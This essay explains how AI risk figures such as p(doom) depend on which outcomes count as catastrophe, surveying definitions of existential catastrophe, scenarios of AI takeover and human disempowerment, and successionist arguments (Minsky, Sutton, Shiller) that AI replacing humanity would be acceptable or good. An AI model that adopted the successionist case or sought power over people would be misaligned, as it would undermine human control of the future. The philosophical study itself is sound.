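# How AI risk estimates depend on whose values define a catastrophe

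## Why the same forecast can give different risk figures

An AI risk estimate is the estimated chance that artificial intelligence will lead to a catastrophe. Researchers, executives and journalists usually give it as a single percentage. It depends on both what a person expects AI to do and which results they would call a catastrophe, so people with the same forecast can report different risks.

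Suppose Ruth and Daniel both think there is a 20% chance that humans will die out and AIs will run the world afterwards. Both also think that, if this happens, there is a 50% chance that the AIs will live rich, conscious lives. When a reporter asks them for the risk of an AI catastrophe, Ruth says 20% and Daniel says 10%.

Ruth and Daniel have both calculated correctly. Ruth counts the end of humanity as a catastrophe whatever follows. Daniel counts it as one only if the world afterwards holds no good lives, which, on their shared forecast, is true in half of the cases where humanity ends. Daniel may well grieve for the people who die, but he reserves the word "catastrophe" for a future that goes badly as a whole.

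### Forecast and value standard

Each of these figures joins a forecast to a value standard. A forecast is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where an outcome is a description of how the world turns out, in words that do not say whether it is good or bad. A value standard is the rule by which a person decides which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Ruth and Daniel's forecast has three outcomes:

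- AIs do not replace humans: 80%
- AIs replace humans and live rich, conscious lives: 20% × 50% = 10%
- AIs replace humans and do not live such lives: 20% × 50% = 10%

The risk figure is the total probability of the outcomes that are catastrophes under the standard. In symbols, risk = Σ p(o) × w(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o, and w(o) is 1 if o is a catastrophe under the standard and 0 otherwise. Ruth and Daniel agree on every p but differ on w for the middle outcome only, so their risk figures differ by ten percentage points.

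Some evidence would also change one figure but not the other. If research convinced both Daniel and Ruth that AIs would flourish in 90% of the cases where they replace humans, Daniel's figure would drop from 10% to 2% and Ruth's would stay the same. If better safety work halved the chance of replacement, both figures would halve. Proof that AIs cannot be conscious would raise Daniel's figure to 20%, matching Ruth's, but they would still disagree about what makes the end of humanity bad.

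Matching figures can also hide a disagreement. A third person, Mei, might share Ruth's standard but put the chance of replacement at only 10%. She and Daniel would then both report a 10% risk and seem to agree, although Daniel thinks human extinction is twice as likely as she does. Averaging doesn't help either. The mean of Ruth's and Daniel's figures is 15%, but neither of them assigns that probability to any outcome they are considering.

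This applies to risk in general, not only to AI. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists the probability of an "unwanted event" among the technical meanings of "risk" (Hansson (2004), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*). An event is unwanted only if someone doesn't want it, so the word carries a value judgment before anyone has measured anything. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Risk* (2013), Hansson argues that many risk assessments contain moral values that analysts need to identify and state.

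The judgment is sometimes easy to miss in a formula. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For AI, Benthall takes the exposure to be, at most, all the human life that would otherwise be lived until the sun burns out. Ruth could accept that, but Daniel would want to subtract the value of the AI lives that replace it, which the formula doesn't include unless someone decides to add it.

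### What a single percentage leaves out

The most common label for such figures is p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The label doesn't specify the forecast or the standard for what counts as a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who use it mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability of extinction only. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a wider definition, close to the broader use Axios describes, and adds that there is no standard method for calculating the number.

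Risk figures from different people can be hard to compare. Axios puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at around 20% and that of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". A reader cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the two disagree about AI, about what counts as a catastrophe, or about neither.

Some of the vagueness in risk figures comes from unstated deadlines and conditions, which are part of the forecast, rather than from values. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things "p(doom)" can refer to, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds a superintelligence. A person can state the deadline and conditions and still not say which values define a catastrophe.

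A few writers do state which catastrophe they mean. At the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) defines "x-risk" as extinction caused by AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a message in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That estimate specifies an event and a deadline. Ruth can use it as it stands, but Daniel cannot, because it contains no information about what the AIs would be like afterwards.

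It is hard to say how much of the spread in published figures comes from values. Axios also reports an estimate of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, who runs the company AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A gap that wide probably comes mostly from different forecasts. But values can change an estimate by more than a factor of two. If Daniel were 95% confident that AI successors would flourish, a 20% chance of replacement would become a 1% risk of catastrophe.

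Another complaint is that all these numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the figure at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is giving a gut feeling. Separating the forecast from the standard for what counts as a catastrophe makes clear what the guess is about, but doesn't make it more accurate.

### The basic terms

Several terms in these debates sound like verdicts and are better read as descriptions.

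*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whether these are the intentions of a developer, a user or a whole society depends on the context. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users meant it to have. It may or may not be conscious, and it may be contented or wretched. An aligned AI may faithfully serve a person with terrible aims.

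In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values hold most of the power, though people may survive. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future, whether or not anyone dies, and it can happen without any seizure of power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Kulveit and others on how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences as AI takes over more of the work. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, "passive loss of control", for when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control.

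*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "extinction" to mean that all living members of *Homo sapiens* have disappeared. It treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, which could happen even while people stay alive and prosperous. The two endpoints can overlap, so adding their probabilities double-counts the futures in which AIs first take control and then let humanity die out.

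A successor is an artificial being or civilisation that takes humanity's place in deciding the future. The word implies no praise and applies equally to a civilisation of unfeeling machines and one full of friendship and music.

### Four value standards

Four value standards are enough to tell the main positions apart. The table applies each to two outcomes that people often argue about.

| Value standard | An outcome is a catastrophe if... | Humans die out and AIs flourish | Humans live in comfort, but AIs decide everything for good |
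|---|---|---|---|
| Human-survival | humans go extinct | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Human-control | humans permanently lose the power to decide their future, whether or not they survive | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Existing-people | most people now alive die because of AI or end up badly off | Depends on how humans die out | Not a catastrophe |
| Impartial-welfare | the future holds little well-being or much suffering, whichever beings live in it | Not a catastrophe | Depends on how all the beings in that future fare |

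Ruth holds the human-survival standard, and Daniel holds the impartial-welfare standard. Someone who holds the existing-people standard could not yet answer the reporter, because the shared forecast does not include how humans die out. The answer would be 20% if the AIs kill everybody within a year, but zero if people have fewer and fewer children and the last human dies peacefully three centuries from now. People can use a standard to classify only the outcomes that the forecast describes in enough detail.

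"Losing control" can mean that people lose power over their own future or that they lose control of an AI system. The human-control standard concerns the first. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system, and they might lose it through disruption even if no AI gains control. An AI that nobody can switch off matters under this standard only so far as it threatens people's power over their future.

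All four are yes-or-no rules, but many people would call both outcomes in the table catastrophes and still think one far worse than the other. Philosophers have proposed more exact definitions of existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent loss of most of the future's value or potential. Greaves compares four approaches to defining it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

### Why replacement by AI differs from an asteroid strike

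For many other threats to humanity, the choice of standard hardly matters. An asteroid big enough to kill every human and most other complex life would kill the people now alive, end the species, end human control over the future, and leave a planet with little or no well-being. That is a catastrophe by all four standards, so Ruth and Daniel would report the same asteroid risk. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that the universe may not stay empty after humans are gone, since another animal species or extraterrestrials might one day fill it. But these possibilities are remote, and the asteroid does nothing to bring them about.

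AI systems that end humanity may continue to exist afterwards. If they could displace eight billion people, they could presumably also run factories, do science and perhaps settle other planets. What remains may matter morally, and different standards for what counts as a catastrophe judge that outcome differently.

An AI civilisation might contain nobody whose welfare counts. *Unpicking Extinction* discusses Nick Bostrom's description of such an "uninhabited society", which is technologically advanced and builds complex structures but has no conscious beings. By the impartial-welfare standard, that world is about as bad as the one the asteroid leaves. A civilisation of AIs that suffer would be worse than either, and *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* allows that space settlement by uncontrolled AI could be worse than settlement by humans or their descendants.

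Daniel's standard does not always give the smaller number. Suppose he and Ruth came to believe that, in some futures where humans survive, people would keep enormous numbers of conscious AIs in misery. Ruth's figure would stay at 20%, but Daniel's would rise and could easily pass hers.

By the existing-people standard, an AI that kills everyone is as bad as an asteroid that kills everyone, because both are equally bad for the people alive at the time. Someone can hold that standard and still accept that the AIs might have a very good future.

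### Who needs the distinction

Forecasters need a definition of catastrophe when they write down the event they are predicting. Harford describes a remedy for vague predictions from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of various AI disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. These events are well defined, but they are measured in money and deaths, so they exclude a world where everyone lives comfortably under permanent AI rule. Someone who defines catastrophe as the loss of human control would need a forecast of that outcome most.

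The same problem arises in the wording of survey questions. Benthall quotes the AI researcher Samuel Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks which outcomes would be similarly bad. A survey respondent who reads such a phrase has to decide this alone, and the published percentage will not show what they decided.

The text that policy makers apply may already set the standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That can happen without anyone dying and, because the definition concerns a single model, without humanity losing its whole future. An official who applies the code but uses an estimate of extinction risk is therefore using a figure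 for a different outcome.

Campaigners have the most to lose when people misunderstand a risk figure. People who hear "a 20% risk of catastrophe" will probably think of their own deaths, and will feel cheated when they learn that the figure includes comfortable futures under AI rule. The opposite error seems worse to me. Someone who takes Daniel's 10% as the chance that AI ends humanity will think the chance is half what Daniel believes it is.

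Anyone stating, reading or comparing these estimates first has to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe. They then have to judge whether any successor could count as a success, and there are serious arguments on both sides. If they think one could, they also have to estimate how good a future run by misaligned AI would be. These steps should come before calculating the risk, under several standards if necessary, and before reading or writing surveys. The last step is to look for policies that Ruth and Daniel could both support.

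## Deciding which outcomes the word catastrophe covers

Ruth and Daniel could each look up "existential catastrophe" and find a published definition that supports their own figure. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sorts definitions of the term into four approaches, based on human extinction, actual loss of value, loss of expected value, and loss of humanity's potential. Human extinction is always a catastrophe under some of these approaches but may not be under others.

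### Extinction, and what has to die out

The simplest definition of catastrophe is human extinction. Greaves rejects it for two reasons. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. Second, the species is not what matters from an impartial point of view. Greaves argues that it need not be a catastrophe if AIs became the dominant beings on Earth, provided they had the two properties that make humans special, which are intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad).

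Greaves therefore amends the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" includes people who have moved to other planets and excludes unrelated alien civilisations, whose survival would not make up for our disappearance. Daniel could accept this wording, but Ruth could not, because AIs that killed everyone and then lived rich lives would themselves be intelligent, sentient life from Earth, so the definition would not cover that outcome.

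The same exemption appears in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no "morally valuable successor" taking its place. In the same collection, MacAskill thinks the chance of "surviving" this century is above 80%, but by this he means avoiding a near-total loss of value. So a future in which humans vanish and admirable AIs carry on would count as survival.

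In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) instead chose the survival of the human species, because it is fairly concrete and most people can agree that it matters. They point out that it is harder to agree on what would benefit humanity, because people's preferences are vague, changeable and often in conflict.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" focuses on "prepotent" AI, a technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. The paper calls a prepotent AI misaligned only if humans could not survive its deployment, which is much narrower than the usual sense of the word. An AI that took all power but kept humanity alive would not count as misaligned, though the paper calls losing control of the future a "highly objectionable risk".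 The paper also mostly sets aside willing extinction, in which humanity could prevent its own end at every point but never does. It notes that "human extinction" should be read in places as involuntary human extinction.

### Value lost in hindsight and in expectation

Most people who study these risks think a definition of catastrophe limited to extinction is too narrow. Greaves gives examples in which people survive but lose most of what could have been good about the future, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level.

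One remedy is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much value the world would lose if humanity vanished immediately and painlessly. This measure includes animals and other beings whose lives depend on what humanity does, but excludes, for example, the pleasures of aliens that humans have never met.

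This definition works only in hindsight. If AIs take over, nobody can be sure whether it was a catastrophe until the AIs' history is over. Daniel's 10% is a figure of this kind, because he counts the futures that turn out to hold no good lives. Judging in hindsight can also give odd results. Helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people might set up a permanent dictatorship. Greaves observes that helping the stranger would then seem to count as an existential catastrophe.

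The alternative is to judge an event by its effect on expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2015) wrote of the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". Greaves adds "of the future of humanity", to keep out the aliens, and turns the idea into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

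E(now) − E(if C) > α × (E(now) − E(if X))

where E is expected value, X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Daniel's risk estimate can differ greatly depending on whether he judges outcomes in hindsight or by expected value. Suppose he scores any future full of good lives at 100, whether humans or AIs live them, and any future without good lives at 0. He forecasts a 90% chance of a good future, so the expected value is now 90. If AIs replaced humans, it would fall to 50, a 44% loss, which is below both thresholds. Replacement in itself is therefore not an existential catastrophe, and Daniel should report zero risk from it.

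If the chance that the AIs would flourish were 40% instead of 50%, replacement would cut the expected value from 88 to 40, a loss of 55%. With α at 50%, replacement would then count as a catastrophe, and Daniel would have to report the full 20%. Under the hindsight definition, the same change in his forecast would raise his figure only from 10% to 12%.

An expected-value definition also has to distinguish causing a disaster from learning about one. In an example from Greaves, a dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that AI technology has made its rule permanent. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery itself does no damage. Greaves therefore prefers to count what an event would cause and ignore what it would reveal. Similarly, if someone proved in 2200 that the AIs ruling in humanity's place had never felt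 anything, the proof would reveal a catastrophe that had already happened.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", which Greaves defines as an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future. Someone who expected AIs to live far better lives than people ever could might count the replacement of people by AIs as a eucatastrophe.

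### Potential, and the words that carry the judgment

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by loss of potential. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covered the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. His 2013 version, which Greaves quotes, covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and, if that life continues, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

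The word "desirable" expresses an explicit value judgment. "Earth-originating intelligent life" contains a less obvious one, because it implies that membership of the human species does not matter. An AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. If it also counts as life, replacement by AI is not extinction in Bostrom's sense, and whether it is a catastrophe depends on whether the AIs' future would be desirable. Ruth and Daniel could both accept Bostrom's definition and still disagree about that.

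In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This need not mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Applying the definition now requires judging what counts as "humanity" and "potential", and Ord deliberately leaves the exact meaning of "potential" open. Greaves examines three ways to specify it.

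Defining potential as the value of the best future still possible would leave out some catastrophes, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. If a dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, the best future is still possible, but most people would want to call the dictatorship's arrival a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises a similar problem for AI. After a takeover, a wonderful future might still be possible in the sense that the AIs could choose it if they wanted to, however unlikely that was.

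Greaves concludes that a definition by potential, properly understood, is a definition by expected value. Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could, but this reading excludes many of the feared outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, because people act badly in them. Dropping the assumption that humanity acts well leaves the ordinary expected value of the future.

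The choice of baseline matters for disappointing futures as well as terrible ones. MacAskill thinks that the future we should expect if we survive is less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Suppose a human government made a future of that quality permanent, with no AI involved. This would count as an existential catastrophe if we measured it against the best feasible future, because about nine tenths of humanity's potential would be gone, but little or nothing would be lost compared with what people could have expected anyway.

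For Carlsmith, an event is an existential catastrophe if it makes the paths that our civilisation could realistically take far less valuable. Applying this definition requires a judgment about value. The word "realistically" excludes remote possibilities, such as the AIs one day regretting a takeover. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith argues from six premises. The fifth is that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

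The sixth premise concerns only power that people lose unintentionally. Carlsmith objects to AIs forcing people to share power with them before people understand what is at stake. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AIs, and he allows that sharing power with them may turn out to be the right path.

### Who counts as humanity

A definition that uses the word "humanity" is only as clear as that word. Ord extends it to any "new kinds of moral agents" that humans give rise to. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons. An AI might do this without feeling anything, or might be sentient but have no grasp of right and wrong. Greaves's "sentient life" and Ord's "humanity" could therefore include different AIs.

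In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen imagines a future in which no human bodies remain but billions of minds run on computers. The first of these minds were made long ago from scans of human brains, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people would feel this is very different from extinction. But if humanity can survive without the biological species, it is hard to say what has to continue for it to survive.

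Mogensen thinks who counts as human depends on why a person cares about human survival. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will look for bodies and minds like those of people today, and may not count radically altered descendants as human. Someone who cares about the values that will govern the future can accept very strange descendants, as long as they became strange for good reasons, meaning that we could endorse each step from us to them. So people decide who is human partly on ethical grounds, not only biological ones. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* uses "humanity forever" for the view that great futures must remain recognisably human in their values.

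Setting a near deadline removes many of the difficult cases. Mogensen notes that the sooner the date, the more likely it is that the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* would be the same event. A reader can probably ignore uploaded minds and distant descendants when an estimate covers the next ten years, but an estimate covering the next thousand has to define "humanity" separately from *Homo sapiens*.

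### Five test cases

Examples show the differences between definitions better than their wording does. In the table, "yes" means that the outcome is a catastrophe under the definition. The five cases are as follows:

- **Uploaded humans:** everyone chooses to move their mind onto a computer, no biological humans remain, and the uploads are conscious and live well.
- **Gradual change:** over many generations people choose to alter themselves until their descendants, who also live well, belong to another species.
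- **Flourishing AIs:** AIs kill everyone and go on to live lives as good as any that humans would have had.
- **AIs without experience:** AIs kill everyone, feel nothing, and never create anything that feels.
- **Comfortable humans:** people live long and pleasant lives, but AIs have taken every important decision out of their hands for good.

| Definition | Uploaded humans | Gradual change | Flourishing AIs | AIs without experience | Comfortable humans |
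|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Involuntary human extinction (Critch and Krueger) | Left open | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (Greaves) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction without a morally valuable successor (Moorhouse and MacAskill) | No | No | No | Yes, if moral value requires experience | No |
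| Loss of most value or expected value (Greaves; Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | No, unless biology matters in itself | No, unless staying like us matters in itself | Depends on whether AI lives can make up for human ones | Yes, by most values | Depends on how much value requires human control |
| Destruction of potential (Bostrom; Ord) | No, if the uploads' future is desirable | No, if the descendants' future is desirable | Depends on whether the AIs can inherit our potential | Yes, by most values | Depends on whether the AIs can inherit our potential |
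| Drastic fall in the value of humanity's realistic paths (Carlsmith) | No, by most values | No, by most values | Depends on whether AI lives can make up for human ones | Yes, by most values | Yes, in Carlsmith's view |

The definitions come closest to agreeing when the AIs have no conscious experience, though some people would still disagree. Mogensen reports that some philosophers think preferences may be enough for moral status, even without conscious experience. If so, unfeeling AIs could be morally valuable successors. Someone who cares almost entirely about preventing suffering also might not mind a world in which nothing can suffer.

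The definitions differ most on whether it is a catastrophe for flourishing AIs to replace humans. It is under the two definitions that require *Homo sapiens* or humans to survive, and it isn't under the two that exempt a good successor. Under the others, the answer depends on the reader's values. People who disagree about whether such a replacement would be good can still use the table.

Comfortable humans pose a different problem, because "no power" can mean several things. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne distinguish a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny, from a loss of control, in which AIs govern politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Their "existential risk" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of autonomy, but not the loss of control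 alone. By this definition, the comfortable humans count as having survived if they can still choose their work, their friends and how to bring up their children, but not if AIs manage all of that too.

Chin and colleagues summarise a similar distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three ways in which AI could disempower people. AIs might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The comfortable humans have lost their say over the future but may still be able to get most of what they want day to day. Anyone who reports a risk of "disempowerment" should state which of these they mean.

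### Describing an outcome or judging it

Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. "No human is alive in 2100" is an example. Observers with opposite ethical views could agree on whether it had come true, so forecasters could score predictions about it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in correspondence with Greaves, suggested that a descriptive definition might also make the subject easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage talk of values.

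Defining catastrophe as human extinction can miss what people care about. If AIs kept ten thousand people in a reserve as a curiosity, humans would not be extinct, so this outcome would not count as a catastrophe. Conversely, a definition that requires *Homo sapiens* to survive would count a slow change into another species as a catastrophe, even if every generation was happy to choose it.

A descriptive definition also reflects the values of whoever chose it. Greaves explains that a writer who replaces evaluative words with descriptive ones relies on their own beliefs about which events would be terrible. A reader with different beliefs may think the description picks out the wrong events. For example, human extinction is a good stand-in for disaster by Ruth's values but a poor one by Daniel's.

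A value-laden definition covers bad outcomes that nobody has thought to list, and it directly addresses what is worth preventing. But nobody can score a forecast about "desirable future development", because judges would disagree about whether it had occurred even if they had all the facts. People can also agree on the wording without noticing that they disagree about which outcomes it covers.

Value-laden definitions can also produce strange results. Carlsmith points out that if an existential catastrophe is just a large fall in the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as one. Similarly, if a writer defines extinction to exclude every case in which good successors replace humans, extinction is bad by definition. "Extinction must be prevented" then sounds like a claim about saving humans, but it would not apply if AIs killed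 all humans and flourished.

Greaves is not convinced that descriptive definitions handle moral disagreement any better. People who disagree about values will either agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad they are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about which events qualify. Greaves doesn't find either clearly better for discussion. But agreement on the events is more useful for comparing percentages, because two figures for the same event differ only if the forecasts differ.

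Carlsmith's last two premises use both kinds of definition but keep them separate. The fifth describes an outcome, the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and the sixth is the judgment that this outcome would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than some of the other claims in the argument. Ruth and Daniel could both use an estimate of that probability, and Daniel could then assign his own probability to the sixth premise, based on how good he thinks the AIs' future would be.

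## Why some people would count replacement by AI as a success

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or acceptable. Daniel is a successionist in this broad sense, because he does not count a world of flourishing AIs as a catastrophe even if no humans are left. Others go further and think people should hope for such a world, or help build it. They look for a worthy successor, an AI so good by their own values that they would prefer that it decide the future.

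Successionists make several different claims, sometimes in a single sentence. "Replacement would be better" is a comparison of two futures. "Replacement would be permissible" means that nobody would do wrong by bringing it about or letting it happen. "Replacement is inevitable" is only a forecast. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A world of happy AIs might be better than ours, but it could still be wrong to kill anyone to get there. If Ruth became certain that AIs will replace humans and still considered that a catastrophe, she would report a risk of 100%.

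Whether a future run by AIs is "better" also depends on what it is compared with. It might be better than an empty planet but worse than a future in which humanity carries on.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the comparison between intelligent machines and children in *Mind Children* (1988). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took it up in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), an essay about escaping the limits of the human body. Minsky points out that medicine has raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which stays near 115 years. He also cites a review of experiments in which nobody could learn and later remember more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, someone who studied twelve hours a day for a century would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

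Minsky's remedy is to replace failing organs, then extend the brain with artificial parts, and finally replace the brain as well. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are who they are because of the knowledge and processes in their brains, and artificial parts could carry on both.
2. People will replace one part after another until no biological parts remain.
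3. The resulting machines will therefore be us, or our descendants.
4. Humanity suffers no loss when its own descendants inherit the Earth.
5. So humanity would lose nothing if these machines inherited the Earth.

AI could replace humanity without anyone having to die. Minsky thinks this is both likely and desirable, since the new minds could live as long as they liked and think a million times faster than we do, so half a minute might seem to them as long as a year. But when he informally polled several groups, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long.

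The argument works best for a person who changes gradually. If a woman replaces her neurons one at a time over forty years, there is a good case that she still exists at the end. But Minsky also uses "mind-children" for new minds that people would build from scratch, and the first two premises don't cover those because they didn't develop gradually from a person. Of the five test cases in the previous section, the argument covers the uploaded humans but not the AIs that kill everyone and then flourish.

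For newly built machines, the argument must rely on the comparison with children. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) draws a "loose parallel" between robots and animal evolution. He compares industrial machines without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates, and expects robots that learn like mammals within about fifty years. But having similar abilities doesn't make robots and animals relatives.

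Children also take after their parents because they share their parents' genes, depend on them for years and grow up in their company. These reasons may not apply to AIs. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* illustrates this with chimpanzees. It treats their evolution into humans as ordinary descent, then imagines chimps that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Few people would call the llamas the chimps' children, even though the chimps, in a way, made them what they are.

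In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher uses the comparison to make a more modest argument, that creating such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This argument requires the offspring to be fairly like us. It supports creating them, but doesn't require that they replace us.

Minsky dismisses the worry that machines might lack experience. He thinks philosophers who raise it are assuming a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He writes that if a machine could switch to another way of looking at a problem whenever it got stuck, anyone who saw it would think it was conscious. That may be true, but it concerns only what an observer would believe. Intelligence does not imply experience, and Daniel needs to know whether anything feels good or bad to the machine.

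### Does inevitable mean good?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is coming:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
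3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs or AI-augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now. This could happen without human extinction, since the augmented humans might be our grandchildren.

The premises are open to challenge. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build. Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons without a world government, which casts some doubt on the first premise, although a ban on superintelligence would have to hold indefinitely to prove Sutton wrong. The fourth premise is also uncertain because power among humans doesn't reliably go to the most intelligent, though the gap between a person and a superintelligence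 could be far larger than the gap between any two people.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the conclusion is still only a forecast. Sutton admits this in the interview and says succession could turn out well or badly. Sutton is more positive elsewhere. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* (2026) describes AI as a great advance that the universe was bound to make, "in which case it should be embraced". According to the National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton told an audience there that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good".

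The inference marked by "in which case" needs another premise, because something can be inevitable and still bad, as a hurricane can. But if some kind of succession is certain, people should compare the possible kinds and try to get the best one, rather than compare succession with no succession. Ruth could agree with that and still think every kind would be a catastrophe.

Sutton also sees a reason for pride in this replacement. He describes the universe as having gone from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now moving on to designed beings. In his account, plants, animals and humans copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designers understand what they make and can therefore change it faster. But a later stage isn't necessarily better, and understanding how a mind works doesn't make that mind happy. Patel also doubts that we understand these systems, and worries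 about handing so much power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

Sutton says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replies that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Patel suggests treating AIs as sensible parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm without planning their careers. This assumes that we can teach AIs such values at least as reliably as we teach them to children.

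On human deaths, Sutton says that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. That rules out a violent takeover, but not a gradual loss of influence that people accept. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, and warns against feeling that we deserve a good future because we were here first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. This claim about how we may treat AIs could be correct even if a world run by them would be worse than ours, just as people are entitled to vote even if they vote badly.

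### Better lives, whoever lives them

The most careful argument that replacement would be better is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which starts from two assumptions about technology. The first is that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness and the ability to fall in love. The second is that we can fairly easily leave out human faults such as cruelty, prejudice, impossible desires and decline with age. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy, and we need not pass them on.

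The full argument is:

1. We will be able to create conscious artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
2. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support better lives if we used them for artificial beings.
3. If we can make future generations much better off, and it costs us comparatively little, we ought to do it, even if this changes who those future beings are.
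4. So, once we can create such beings, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

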